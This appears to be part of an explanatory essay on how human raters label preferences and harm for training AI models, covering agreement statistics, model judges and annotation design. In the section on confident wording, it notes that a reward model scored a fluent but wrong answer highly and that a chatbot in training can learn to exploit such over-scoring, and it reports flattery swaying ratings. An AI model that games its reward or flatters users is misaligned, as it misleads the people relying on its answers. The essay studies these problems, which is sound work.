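Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing.

At first the scores are nearly meaningless. Training improves them by reducing a penalty, the loss, for each comparison:

**loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred)**

If the current scores give the rater's choice a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. If they give it 10%, the loss is 2.30, and training changes the model more. OpenAI got many comparisons from each request by having raters rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

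### When raters split 60 to 40

Suppose 60% of all possible raters prefer the short necklace answer. If the developer collected every vote, the loss would be lowest when the model gave the short answer a 60% chance of winning, which would accurately summarize the raters' opinion. That chance corresponds to a score lead of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

OpenAI usually paid for one label per comparison. If 60% of raters would choose the short answer and 40% the long one, that label has a 40% chance of recording the minority's choice. Over 1,000 similar pairs, about 600 labels would favour the short answer and 400 the long one, so the reward model could still learn the correct average preference. But the same labels could come from raters who all preferred the short answer for 600 of the requests and the long answer for the other 400, so one label per pair can't distinguish disagreement among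 raters from differences between requests.

Buying more labels for each comparison doesn't help the training data reflect divided opinion if the developer keeps only the majority's choice. If 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, it would win the majority vote 65% of the time with three raters, 68% with five and 98% with 101. Adding raters therefore makes the training data more one-sided, even though opinion is still split 60–40.

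Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the preference further. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. At the optimum of that trade-off, a lead multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer by e^(lead / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. They set β to 0.05 for their final models. If a chatbot initially gave the short and long necklace answers equally often, a lead of 0.41 would multiply the odds by about 3,300, and it would give the short answer more than 99.9% of the time. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, but the calculation shows that even with a perfectly accurate reward model, training can turn a 60% preference into a chatbot that gives the same answer almost every time.

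### The early agreement figures

In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters and researchers each picked the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, and they chose the same one only 38% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues therefore wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers. They also had raters compare only two summaries at a time, so their agreement figures aren't directly comparable with the 38%.

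Raters in the new project agreed with researchers 77% of the time on the pairs that researchers had labelled most, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Raters agreed with other raters on 72% of the training data. All three figures exclude comparisons in which either person was indifferent. The researchers had written the instructions, yet they agreed with one another no more often than with raters, so better training for raters would probably not have removed most of the disagreement. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but they may have either corrected each other's errors or just settled on a shared answer.

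For InstructGPT, the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI encouraged raters to mark ties but dropped the ties before training.

Anthropic's raters and researchers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, excluding ties and the weakest preferences. This figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were unusually hard because their reward model also did worse on them. Anthropic had selected the raters for the quality of their writing and their conversations with the model, without checking their agreement with anyone.

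In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Pairs of them agreed 81% of the time when both chose a winner, and 63% of the time when ties counted as a third possible answer. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as a judge, agreed with people 85% of the time on the first measure and 66% on the second.

These figures are easier to compare as kappas. If raters choose two options equally often and there are no ties, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. With three equally common answers, chance agreement is 33%.

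| Project | Who was compared | Ties | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Rater and researcher | Excluded | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | Excluded | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Two raters | Excluded | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two training raters | Assumed excluded | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two separate raters | Assumed excluded | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Rater and researcher | Excluded | 63% | 0.26 |
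| MT-bench, 2023 | Two people | Excluded | 81% | 0.62 |
| | Two people | Counted | 63% | 0.45 |
| | GPT-4 and a person | Excluded | 85% | 0.70 |
| | GPT-4 and a person | Counted | 66% | 0.49 |

The table contains 63% twice, once with a kappa of 0.26 and once with 0.45, because agreeing by luck is harder with three options.

Estimating kappa as 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, requires balanced answers. Preference datasets usually have them because neither position wins much more often than the other. When answers are unbalanced, the estimate can be badly wrong. In one check reported in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time, so 2A − 1 would give 0.96, but the actual kappa was −0.010 because both chose the same option for nearly every item.

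As with the songs, agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are to judge. In the MT-bench data, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Stiennon and colleagues found agreement rates from about 65% to 85%, depending on the rater and the difficulty of the pair.

### Why agreement doesn't give accuracy

The formula Spencer used for verdicts, (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2, would convert an agreement rate (A) of 73% into an accuracy of 84%, and 63% into 75%. But it assumes that every pair has a right answer, and there is none when the choice depends on whether someone prefers short answers.

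Very different groups of raters can produce the same 73% agreement. In one group, every pair of answers has a better one, and each rater picks it 84% of the time. In another, raters make no mistakes, but they all prefer the same answer on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. Two of these raters would agree on all of the 46% and, on average, half of the 54%, which again makes 73%. The formula gives an accuracy of 84% for both groups, although most of the pairs in the second case have no better answer.

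Asking the same people again can help to separate random error from differences in taste. Raters who err at random would repeat 73% of their own choices, while raters with settled tastes would repeat nearly all of them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test, in which 10 people compared answers that used a chatbot's memory of the user in different ways. Three days later, they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences but only 17 of 29 slight ones.

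The sample is small, and switching to "about the same" counted as a change, but people with settled tastes should still have been much more consistent. If raters contradict themselves this often, some of the disagreement between raters can't reflect lasting differences in what they want.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, relate preference comparisons to research on opinion surveys. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again after some months. Some respondents have no opinion but answer anyway, and others put one together from whatever comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but are more doubtful that they do on value-laden questions such as political neutrality and emotional support.

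### Newer datasets

People comparing open-ended answers don't agree much more often than they did in 2020. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, each judged by three experts. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and lowest for the arts (0.35).

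The paper calls 71.4% a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels, and its own model reached 65.7%. But the limit could be much higher. If the wider pool of experts would split about 83 to 17 on every pair, a model that always picked the larger side would match a three-person majority 92% of the time. The limit is 71.4% only if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which the pool would split evenly. Three votes per pair aren't enough to tell these cases apart, because both produce the same share of unanimous panels.

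Reported agreement is much higher for some datasets because of how their makers selected the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons. The weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Three to five people rated each pair on a six-point scale. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those were far apart.

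That rule can make raters appear to agree when they don't. If five people each toss a coin, at least three must get the same result, so keeping the three most similar results always gives perfect agreement. The effect is less extreme on the six-point scale, but it could still occur with the necklace answers. If three raters call the short answer slightly better and two call the long one slightly better, the rule keeps the first three ratings and the record contains no disagreement.

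Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets from before this kind of filtering, and found weighted kappas of only 0.27 and 0.39. Better annotation accounts for some of the gap between raw and published figures. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the contractor introduced more checks, though the project also discarded about half of all ratings.

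### Labels from models

Developers increasingly use language models as raters. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used datasets from 2023, took their labels from GPT-4, and later collections mix human and model labels. In some newer projects, people check labels that a model has already assigned. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), for example, people verified automatic labels on 1,331 pairs of legal answers. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with one another about 80% of the time and with the automatic labels about as often. Either rate would give a kappa near 0.6 if the options were balanced.

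There is no public count of the share of training labels that now comes from models. People still do some of the labelling at the largest companies. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models. The researchers' own project used more than 6,400 people and prohibited them from using language models.

The main argument for model judges, apart from cost, is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with one another close to 80% of the time, with ties allowed, and agreement between a person and a model reached 90%. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found 87% agreement between a model and people and 89% between people (kappas of 0.71 and 0.76). Its raters decided whether an answer broke a specific rule, which is easier to agree on than which answer is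 better.

In the MT-bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. This doesn't mean GPT-4 judged better than they did. A person with an unusual view disagrees with most others, while a judge that always sides with the majority avoids this. Such a judge could match a randomly chosen person up to 89% of the time in that study, even with no information the raters lacked. Model judges are useful to a developer who wants to predict the majority view, but they don't show how large the minority is.

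Agreement among models is even weaker evidence, since they may share training data and tendencies. The models in *TaP* agreed more than 90% of the time. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four model judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether legal answers were supported by their sources, but kappa was low because they labelled 86% of the answers fully supported.

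The MT-bench researchers found some shared biases through direct tests. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time, and an early version of Claude only 24%. They also padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. Claude and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 21 cases and GPT-4 in two. These models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges. The tests are still useful because they don't depend on human agreement.

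Reward models can also differ greatly in how often they agree with people. *DualEval* (2026) tested a proprietary model and a public one on comparisons in which people had chosen a clear winner. Depending on the subject, the proprietary model picked the same winner 72% to 88% of the time, and the public one 57% to 71%. Both agreed with people most often on mathematics.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters had clearly divided on 39% of the pairs in the first and 24% in the second. The researchers read samples of these and recorded every cause that seemed to apply, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

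| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

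One unclear request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One model described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt. Both interpretations are reasonable, so a rater can only guess which one the user meant. Raters disagreed about refusals when one answer said physical discipline is never an acceptable way to train a pet and the other listed acceptable methods.

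Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their examples partly support this, but the method could easily miss carelessness. If someone clicks at random between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one, the result looks the same as a disagreement about length. The researchers had to infer the reasons afterwards, and their agreement with one another was moderate, with kappas just under 0.6.

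*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour, which gives some idea of how common careless work is. Carelessness doesn't explain all disagreement, though. *HREF* (2024) admitted only raters who got at least nine of ten easy comparisons right, and their agreement on the real items was still only 67%.

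Raters may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" could mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Asking each rater again wouldn't reveal this, because they could all apply their own meanings consistently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic causes of disagreement like these from random ones, since a model can learn to predict only the systematic ones.

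Agreement between raters can also be high because the answers they compare are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. For example, some people who tell a chatbot about a loss might want a religious reply, but raters can't choose one if the models offer only secular ones. When the researchers asked a model for four answers reflecting diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method to collect more than 233,000 comparisons, including over 2,500 sets of answers with at least ten raters each.

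### Confident wording and flattery

When people agree, they may all be responding to the same misleading feature. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowd workers' error reports with those of experts on outputs from models instructed to write more or less assertively. The crowd workers trusted assertive answers more and were less likely to notice factual errors in them.

Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred answers with broken web links. Its reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other explained the Electoral College fluently but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The model scored the second much higher. Researchers had written both answers, so they were unlike the training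 data, but a chatbot in training can also learn to give unusual answers that the model scores too highly.

Length also affects raters' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, but only about 65% after adjusting for length. Longer summaries can be better because they cover more, so the five-point difference may not all be bias.

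Raters' own explanations don't reveal much about these influences. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that features linked to flattery, such as agreeing with the user's beliefs, sway people's judgments. Yet in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 1.4% of raters' written reasons mentioned such features and 5.9% mentioned style, while 90% mentioned helpfulness, correctness or similar qualities. The HelpSteer2 researchers took this as a sign that their instructions had kept raters focused on substance, but few people would write that they chose an answer because it flattered the user, and many wouldn't realise they had. A better test would vary only an answer's tone or its agreement with the user and check whether the ratings change.

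Like a preference for long answers, a rater's preference for answers that agree with their views isn't necessarily an error, but a developer may not want to train a model to satisfy it.

### Filtering contested pairs or keeping the votes

Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with large disagreements because they thought the task was too subjective or the raters had missed something important. Their reward models then scored about ten percentage points above the previous best on two standard tests. But those tests mostly measure whether a model recognises correct answers in areas such as mathematics and code, so they are a good check on whether filtering removed mistakes but a poor check on whether it removed legitimate differences in taste.

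Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering labels generally made their reward models less accurate. Labels from unsure raters were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and leaving out the raters with the lowest agreement didn't help. A noisy vote still contains some information, which matters more when most pairs have only one vote.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the share of votes instead of a single label, so the necklace pair would enter the data as 60–40. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) adds that discarding disagreement as error removes real differences in values. Coyne favours the vote share when raters are evidence of a community's divided standards, but accepts a single label when they stand in for the developer or report facts.

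Zhang and colleagues tested what reward models learn from contested data. A model trained on majority choices gave its preferred answer a 79% chance of winning when raters agreed, and still gave it 66% when most raters had called the pair a tie. Training on every individual vote made the model less confident overall but didn't teach it to distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. The researchers therefore built reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer. These distinguished the two kinds of pair better, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

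Keeping every vote also has a drawback, because careless clicks then look like minority opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether raters give the same answer when they see an item again or in different words, and giving less weight to those who don't. This seems better than filtering by disagreement, since raters who consistently hold a minority view would keep their full weight. The choice of which raters to drop can also change the labels. In a dataset of harm ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

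None of these methods stops reinforcement learning from turning a 60% preference into something the chatbot does almost every time. To prevent that, the developer has to change how the chatbot responds when people disagree, for instance by having it ask how much detail the user wants. This change may lower the chatbot's scores if the developer uses language models as judges. Zhang and colleagues found that such judges consistently preferred one response even when people were split, and gave lower scores to models that asked the user to clarify an unclear request.

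## Harm labels: facts, rules and differences between groups

Developers also ask raters to judge single answers for harm, and the result depends heavily on the question. In one test of a chatbot, a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied, "Great! I will be here when you return!" A reader might call the reply harmless because it doesn't help anyone hurt anybody, but still find it offensive. If the developer has a rule against encouraging racial violence, the same reader might be unsure whether such a stock phrase breaks it. These judgments don't contradict one another because they answer different questions.

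In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), 104 American raters judged this conversation. Sixty-one rated it unsafe, 35 rated it safe and 8 were unsure, so two raters picked at random would have agreed 46% of the time. Each rater answered 16 questions about different kinds of risk, and a yes to any of them counted as "unsafe", so even the 61 may have had different objections.

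Raters also judge harm to themselves differently from harm to other people. When raters in *Just a strange pic* (2025) scored AI-generated images for both, their scores for harm to themselves were lower and more consistent. This may be because people know their own reactions better than other people's, or because low scores have less room to vary.

### Facts and violations

A developer could try to avoid the ambiguity by asking raters only about facts. They would say whether a comment contains obscene language, and a program would then apply the rule against such language. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking raters directly whether the comment breaks the rule.

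The researchers wrote four short rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and a comment policy for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or snippets of text, and 20 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled every item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone said yes to at least one feature. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

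The factual condition produced more violations under all four rules, although the two methods should logically give the same results. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The two conditions gave significantly different results for 3.5% of individual comments, 37.8% of meals, and 63% of the meals whose factual labels were contentious.

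Arithmetic may explain part of the gap. Someone who wrongly says yes to one factual question in ten will, over three questions, report a violation for about 27% of items with none of the features. People in the normative condition also marked 11 of the 12 features less often, which suggests that arithmetic isn't the whole explanation. But this may be because those who had just said that a meal broke no rule had little reason to mark it as sugary.

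Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations. They told another group what the judgment was about, such as whether the clothes suited an office or school, but a gap remained. Neither asking about compliance instead of violation nor asking about the features first made a significant difference. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could hurt someone. For example, a dog's owner could lose their home if someone wrongly finds a violation, but not if someone only misdescribes the dog. The answers had no such consequences in the experiment, so the effect might be larger in real enforcement.

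The difference carried over to models trained on the labels. The researchers trained small image and text classifiers on each kind of label, then tested them against people's direct judgments of violations. Classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more violations. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels. For comments, normative labels improved a small text model's accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.1%. These models are old, but a better one would not remove the problem, because it would only learn the factual labels more accurately.

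"Accuracy" here means agreement with people who judged violations directly. This is the right standard for a developer who wants to imitate how people enforce rules. But if a school wants its sugar limit applied exactly as written, the lenient labels are wrong.

Courts face a similar choice about the order of questions. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an experiment by Simon and Mahan in which jurors were less likely to convict if they first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act.

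### Raters' own views and the developer's view

A developer must also decide whose view of harm the labels should record. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own beliefs, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief, which the developer has written into the guidelines. A researcher studying how opinions of hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a model to enforce its policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that the creators of most datasets chose neither approach deliberately, so the labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one rule.

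Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for factual labels, which can cause confusion. Their term would cover both of Röttger's approaches, because even prescriptive raters say whether a post fits a definition, not whether its author broke a rule.

To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

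| Instructions | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group's result suggests that the second group agreed more because its guidelines were detailed. Raters in the third group had only a short definition, and they disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal views, so they probably fell back on their own opinions. The difficulty of the posts can't explain the second group's higher agreement, because every group rated the same ones.

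*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) also found that a definition doesn't guarantee agreement. Of its 56 participants, 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct and 31 did not. Agreement was very low overall, with alphas between 0.18 and 0.29. But the definition apparently changed what people wanted to ban. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for the others. They called the same share hate speech, which suggests that they treated "hate speech" and "should be banned" as the same question.

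### What detailed guidelines measure

A rise in kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 does not show that detailed guidelines improve measurement, because agreement could rise just as much under bad guidelines. Suppose one company's guidelines count a slur as hateful even when members of the targeted group use it among themselves, and another company's do not. Raters within each company could reach 0.78 while the two companies' labels for those posts were opposite.

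*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of raters who didn't follow the definitions they were given. People and three language models applied the same long definitions of harm to 392 conversations. On non-violent crime, three people were not unanimous on 118 of the conversations, and the three models were not unanimous on 33. The researchers then examined 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found two common mistakes by the people. Some filed a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of applying the definition. Others flagged something alarming that the definition did not cover, such as a death threat with no identifiable target.

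Using the wrong category is a mistake under almost any view of the task, but flagging the death threat is a mistake only because the definition's author decided that a threat needs a target. Many people would consider an untargeted death threat harmful, and their labels are evidence of that even if they misapplied the definition. The models' greater agreement suggests that they can apply the definition consistently, but not that the definition captures harm.

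Detailed guidelines therefore improve measurement when the developer wants to know whether an answer breaks its policy, because the guideline writers' choices are then the standard. To measure harm itself, someone has to check those choices against other evidence. One useful test would be to have two teams independently write guidelines for the same purpose, then give each set to a different group of raters. If agreement were high within the groups but low between them, the raters would mostly be repeating the writers' choices.

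Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines also let outsiders see and challenge those choices. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each item, which datasets normally don't show. A developer could then find the guideline that led to a disputed set of labels and rewrite it.

### A hundred raters for one conversation

Descriptive annotation needs many more raters per item, because three or five people can't represent a population. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of safety ratings for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For the larger set, 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received about 70 ratings. For the smaller set, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations.

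The researchers removed 19 raters from the smaller set for poor work, which left 57 women and 47 men. Of these 104 raters, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half belonged to Generation Z. Just over 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Aroyo and colleagues report a high level of disagreement among raters, but which racial group agreed most depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did, as measured by inter-rater reliability. White raters had the largest share who chose the most popular answer.

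Company experts who write rater guidelines and oversee safety evaluations also labelled the 350 conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse was true of 4%.

Removing poor raters also changed the balance of men and women on the panel. The researchers looked for people who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Based on the totals before and after, they removed 14 of the 61 men (23%) but only 5 of the 62 women (8%). The men may have been more careless, but if some of them were quick and sincere, the filter affected any later comparison between men and women.

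### Which group differences remain

In the lynching conversation, 16 of 23 Black raters (70%) said "unsafe", compared with 9 of 25 White raters (36%). The history of racial violence in the United States makes a real difference plausible. But with groups this small, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about one in fifty conversations that divided raters as evenly. A few such gaps are therefore almost inevitable among hundreds of conversations.

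Homan and colleagues therefore analyzed more than 100,000 ratings from both sets together. Their statistical models gave every rater and every conversation a separate baseline, so that one very strict person's ratings would not be mistaken for a difference between groups. The models estimated the effects of race, gender, age and education together.

With the other traits held constant, ratings did not clearly differ by race alone, except for a mixed group of seven people. The model's estimated probability that men and women differed at all was 89%, but the probability that the difference was large was only 38%. Combinations of traits had clearer effects. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call conversations unsafe, while East Asian women's odds of doing so were about half those of White men.

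The severity of a conversation also affected Indigenous raters' labels more than White raters' labels. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 points. This result comes from just ten Indigenous raters, so a few unusual people could have strongly influenced it.

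Age had a strong effect, but the paper is contradictory about the direction. In one passage, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, and in another, younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe".

Racial groups can disagree about individual conversations even when their average ratings show no clear difference. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, point out that if men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, the two groups can have identical averages while disagreeing about both. They therefore compared the splits within each demographic group with those in random groups of the same size, one comment at a time. In the DICES ratings for racial and other bias, the splits had significant links with race in both sets and with gender in the larger one. All the links were small, no more than about 0.13 in either direction on a scale from −1 to 1. *GRASP*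 (2023), which used a different test on the smaller set, also found systematic disagreement along demographic lines.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that about 20 raters per item are enough to measure such splits, because adding more improves the measurement very little. Using 20 would cost much less than DICES did. They knew of no other dataset with enough raters per item to check this figure, so it may not apply elsewhere.

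### Newer harm datasets

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 100 Americans on each of 150 requests to an AI system. The researchers chose mostly borderline requests from 62,612 that a language model had written at different levels of harm. People rated how harmful a helpful answer would be on a scale from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). These examples gave raters the shared reference points that people judging punitive damages in dollars had lacked.

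Features of the requests, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. A demographically balanced panel is still worthwhile if it is supposed to represent the public, but most of the disagreement would remain within each group.

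The 27% also gives a rough lower limit for reliability. If at least that much of the variation comes from differences between requests, a single rater's reliability is at least 0.27. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 100 raters then has a reliability of at least 0.97.

Projects with fewer raters per item report very different reliability for different kinds of harm. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) had people label tweets, while *Rating the Raters* (2026) analyzed people's answers to separate questions about hateful comments:

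| Source | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Adult content | kappa 0.71 |
| | Violent or non-violent hate | kappa 0.67 |
| | Hateful, offensive or neutral | kappa 0.50 |
| | Scam | kappa 0.25 |
| *Rating the Raters* | Respect | alpha 0.81 |
| | Insult | alpha 0.72 |
| | Humiliation | alpha 0.64 |
| | Dehumanisation | alpha 0.55 |

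A single figure for "harm" would hide these differences. People can see adult content in a tweet, but they often can't tell whether an offer is a scam without checking it. Whether a comment dehumanises someone also seems more open to interpretation than whether it is respectful.

One rater's personal cutoff can also change the figures. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell to 39% when a new person joined two experienced raters. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, and the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. If all three judged the same items, these rates mean the newcomer must have disagreed with each of the others on at least 36% of them, even if all three ranked the items identically from least to most stigmatising.

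### Rare harms

Percent agreement is especially misleading when harm is rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a paper on posts from Myanmar, gives an extreme example in which one of 100 posts is hateful. One rater finds it and the other labels all 100 as harmless. They agree 99% of the time even though the second rater missed the only hateful post, and kappa is zero.

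The 392 conversations labelled under long definitions show the same problem in real data. Three people disagreed about harassment in only 17 of them. If the labels were yes or no, pairs of those people agreed about 97% of the time on average. That looks much better than the roughly 80% for non-violent crime, but whether it is better depends on how common harassment was. If 20% of all the answers were "harassment", kappa would be about 0.91. If only 2% were, it would be about 0.26, because at least 17 of the roughly 23 "harassment" answers would be on conversations where the three people disagreed.

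The choice of agreement statistic can also change how models compare. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of several models' outputs. For Claude models and GPT-5, agreement was high on Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales, but low on Krippendorff's alpha. Most disagreements about these models were by one point on the scale, while raters of Mistral's models disagreed by wider margins. A developer who looked only at alpha might wrongly conclude that raters were confused about the Claude outputs.

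For rare harms, it helps to report how often a second rater also flags an item the first flagged. In the Myanmar example, this never happened. Developers can also add more harmful items to the test set to measure agreement on more cases. But kappa from such a set doesn't apply to ordinary conversations, where harm is much less common.

### Inattention and lasting disagreement

Researchers who favour descriptive annotation often treat disagreement as evidence of legitimately different values, but Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that it may come from either different beliefs or error. Li and colleagues excluded 8 of their 108 participants for failing attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a rating between 40 and 60. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but someone can pass all of them and still answer borderline questions almost at random.

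Repeated items provide a better test, as they do for preference comparisons, and they make it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement is lasting. Suppose raters give the same yes-or-no answer to an item a second time with probability R, and two different raters agree with probability A. If people's answers vary at random around a settled view, and everyone is equally inconsistent, the share of items on which two raters have lasting differences is:

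**lasting disagreement = (R − A) / (2R − 1)**

In Röttger's descriptive group, two raters gave a post the same label 73.9% of the time on average (A = 0.739). If raters would repeat 90% of their answers when asked again, then two raters had lasting differences on about 20% of the posts. If they would repeat only 75%, the figure is about 2%, and nearly all the disagreement came from individual raters answering inconsistently.

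*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends such checks for subjective labels. Its researchers knew of no earlier work on hate speech that had used them.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar language models' responses are, has a good design for checking raters. Raters saw some pairs of responses again after a long delay, in reverse order. The delay makes it harder for raters to remember their first rating, and the reversal exposes those who always favour the same side. Raters also saw pairs of identical responses, which should get the highest similarity score. A harm dataset could check raters in a similar way by including plainly dangerous and plainly innocent requests.

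These extra items are necessary because a careless rater can be perfectly consistent. Someone who marks every conversation "safe" will repeat every answer, while a thoughtful rater who changes their mind will look inconsistent.

Homan and colleagues flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, but inspected each rater's answers before removing anyone. Repeated items could have helped them tell careless raters from sincere ones with rare views.

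PluriHarms provides indirect evidence that some disagreement is stable. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's ratings, it predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of about 20 points out of 100. The error was about 25 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Random answers would not have improved its predictions, so people must differ in consistent ways. Some of those differences may only reflect how people use the scale.

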